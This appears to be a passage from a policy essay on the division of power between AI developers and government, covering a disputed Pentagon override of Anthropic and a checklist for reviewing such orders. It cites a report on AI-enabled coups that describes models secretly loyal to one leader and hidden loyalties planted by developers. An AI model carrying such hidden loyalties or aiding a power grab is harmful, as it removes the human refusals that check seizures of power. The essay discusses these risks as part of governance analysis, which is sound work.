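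The power to direct a developer is more dangerous than the power to stop one. If Hegseth had successfully used the Defense Production Act, the government would have obtained a model without the restriction on watching its own citizens. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains that anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. If AI systems did that work, those refusals would disappear. The report's main concerns are models that are loyal to one leader, loyalties that developers hide inside a model, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems.

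Secret review programmes can create that kind of access. Officials who examine a model before release may learn what it can do months before the public does, and their colleagues will want to use the model. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, while the Pentagon was still defending its claim that the company was a security risk.

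If governments stay out, however, this power stays with the few executives who already decide what the most capable models will do and for whom. Voters can't remove them, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements for restraining their own leaders have serious gaps. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" had merit, even if his remedy was unlawful. Davidson and his colleagues apply their warning to company leaders as well as heads of state. An executive who can refuse the army for good reasons could also refuse for bad ones, or secretly help one side in a political struggle.

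Dividing power between AI developers and the government is safer than giving all of it to either one. The agency that can halt a model shouldn't be able to use that model, choose its customers or dictate the opinions the model expresses. A different body should handle government purchases, and courts should be able to check both. The division would be imperfect, because stopping one company's model always helps its rivals, and a determined president can put pressure on several agencies at once.

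Legislatures can also decide some questions themselves instead of leaving them to the developer or the intervening authority. Congress could prohibit the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans and set rules for autonomous weapons. Amodei and Hegseth were arguing over questions that a democracy would normally settle by statute. The phrase "all lawful uses" would have been much less alarming if the law had already answered those questions.

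### A checklist for a proposed override

A court could ask an authority that has issued an order the questions below, and a legislature could write them into the statute that creates the power. The last column shows what can wait if the danger is imminent.

| Question | What the authority should produce | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statute authorise this kind of order? | A provision that covers the activity, whether training, internal use or release | Can't wait |
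| What is the ground for acting? | A structural failure or an imminent danger, described without relying on dislike of the decision | Can't wait |
| Has the developer answered the evidence? | The factual case it received, and its reply | Can follow within days |
| Would a company that had kept quiet get the same order? | Its treatment of others that behaved in the same way | Can't wait |
| Would a milder measure work? | The alternatives it considered, and why each would fail | A short list at once, and a fuller one before any renewal |
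| When did it write its reasons? | A dated explanation from before the decision, public except for real secrets | A short statement at once |
| Who assessed the risk? | An assessor who doesn't buy from the developer, compete with it or own shares in a rival | Can follow within days |
| Who checked the technical claims? | Test results, or an expert's written opinion and a reply to any expert who disagreed | An initial check at once |
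| What do officials gain? | A ban on using the model, or directing its use, through the same power | Can't wait |
| Can a judge suspend the order in time? | A hearing date, and a judge who is allowed to see the secret evidence | Within days |
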